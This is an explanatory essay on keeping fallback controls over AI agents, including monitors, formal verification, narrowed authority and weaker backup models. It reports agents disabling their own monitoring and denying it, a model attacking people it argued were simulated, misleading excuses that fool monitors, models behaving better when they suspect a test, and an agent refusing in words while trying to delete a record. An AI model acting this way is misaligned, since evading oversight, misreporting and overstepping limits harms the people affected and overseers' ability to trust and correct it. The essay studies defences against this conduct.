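The improvement in newer Claude models may also be smaller than it looks. They suspected that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model concluded in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently when it believes they are real. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its working record and could have attacked more often with more space. In Anthropic's simulation of a similar incident of its own, Opus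 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates the company called concerning.

The last column shows that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of an obstacle, such as an account they could not open. A backup that is harmless because it is less able can still be a good backup. But the primary may already have opened the accounts and found the passwords before the switch, so the weaker model would no longer face the obstacles that used to stop it. This may partly explain why both models continued the attack they inherited from Mythos 5. An operator can reduce the risk by cancelling the primary's passwords and giving the backup its own, with access only to what it needs.

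### Keeping the switch out of the agent's reach

In an aircraft, engineers can put the monitor on a separate computer that the primary controller cannot alter. But a coding agent's job is to alter software, and its permissions may extend to the software that monitors it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with the monitoring switched off. The company had not established whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to avoid being monitored.

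The reason agents turn off a monitor matters for retraining them and for deciding whether to trust their account of events. It matters less for the switch to a simpler model, because a monitor that is off cannot raise an alarm, whatever the reason.

The obvious remedy is ordinary computer security. The operator runs the monitor and the switch under an account the agent cannot use, and gives programs network access and passwords only while the monitor reports that it is watching them. A program the agent started without monitoring could then do very little. This is harder to do when the agent's task is to maintain the systems on which the monitor runs. A person would have to approve each change to them, which loses some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

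An agent can still influence a separate monitor through what it writes. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated. It argued, for example, that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the work to continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finished tasks.

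A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may fail to flag harmful behaviour because of the excuse. For this reason, Anthropic's monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident at the company. A monitor also cannot rely on the agent to mention possible harm, because in AISI's replication of the incident, the models considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked.

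Earlier models showed a simpler version of the gap between words and actions. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". One agent refused in writing, then read the patient file several times and tried to run code to delete the record. In a harmless task, another agent calculated a company's average profit correctly, then repeated the calculation until it ran out of turns.

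Yu and colleagues propose a Simplex-style interceptor that compares an agent's stated intentions with its tool calls, tracks what it has already done, and ends the run if necessary. When they tested it by replaying recorded failures, it caught the violations they had observed and stopped no harmless work. This is weak evidence that it would work for current agents, because the recordings cover only four tasks and GPT-4o-era models. A replay also cannot show what an agent would try after being blocked. But the design has a clear advantage over a monitor that judges only the agent's explanations, because it also checks the agent's actions and can detect a deleted record even if the agent misdescribes what it did.

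### Proofs, narrower authority and doubts about weaker backups

Supporters of formal guarantees would address these problems with mathematical proofs. Guaranteed Safe AI, an approach researchers proposed in 2024, requires a model of how the world responds to an AI's actions, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI will produce only those outcomes. Such a proof would cover untested situations and hold whatever the agent's motives were. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, has supported related work through its Safeguarded AI programme.

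Soteria has the same three parts on a small scale. Its descriptions of what each tool does are the model of the world, its formulas define acceptable behaviour, and its verifier checks the plan. It shows that the approach can work where an agent acts through a few well-described tools. Extending the world model to colleagues, customers and the open internet is the difficult part. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a whole agent can be given absolute guarantees, because language models and their surroundings are both unpredictable, and aim for bounds on probability instead. Supporters can fairly answer that many valuable tasks do not need the open internet, and that operators could keep agents within settings they can model.

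Limiting an agent's authority requires less theory. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to score AI advice to chemical plant operators, with three levels of authority for the AI. At the lowest, the AI can only explain and recommend. At the next, it can propose corrections within set bounds for a person to approve. At the highest, it can propose actions within a predefined operating range, still subject to safety checks. The AI's authority can shrink during an incident, for example if a sensor becomes unreliable, but the AI cannot gain authority by arguing that it needs more.

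The scoring treats "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as correct answers when the evidence is poor or the AI lacks the authority to act. An AI that correctly identifies a loss of cooling in a reactor still fails if it recommends a step it has no authority to take, and good marks elsewhere cannot make up for this. The scoring is a useful correction to tests that reward only finished tasks, but it is at an early stage, with two plant profiles and a draft white paper. It evaluates proposed actions and does not control a plant.

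In the migration example, the first alarm could narrow the agent's authority by removing its permission to delete while letting it continue to copy and compare. No knowledge would be lost, because the same agent would keep working. Limits can also work when the agent has misunderstood its situation. If Mythos 5 had had no connection to the outside internet, its belief that the maintainer was simulated would have harmed nobody. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise call it essential to build test environments in which a model cannot act outside the permitted scope, even if it tries. But a useful agent needs some authority, and an agent allowed to edit a company's code can do a lot of damage with that permission alone.

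Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, would build a form of fallback into the primary model itself. It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The rule addresses the cause that AISI suspects, because a model that learns to treat failure as acceptable has less reason to justify bypassing an obstacle. It also avoids the problems of a handover. But it relies on the primary model, which the operator does not trust. Mythos 5 continued its attack in 3 of 25 runs despite a direct instruction, so such a rule can make alarms rarer but cannot replace switching to a simpler model.

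Some researchers are studying how a weaker model that people trust could take over from a stronger one they suspect. The most serious doubt about such arrangements is that the gap in ability between the two models may become too wide. If an agent spends a week redesigning a billing system in ways the weaker model cannot follow, the weaker model can neither finish the work nor judge whether it is sound, and a person may not be able to either. There is already some sign of this in the Soteria tests, where the weaker Claude model completed about half as many long computer tasks as the stronger one.

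The best answer to this doubt is that the backup only has to leave things in a safe state, not finish the work. A car's backup only has to bring it to a safe stop, and the billing agent's backup only has to return the shop to the old system. A very simple program could do that if the old system still runs, its data is up to date and the staff remember how to use it. Each of these costs money, and the shop will be more tempted to stop paying with every month that the new system works well. Once the shop switches off the old system and only the strong model can operate the new one, the shop has no fallback, however good its monitor is.
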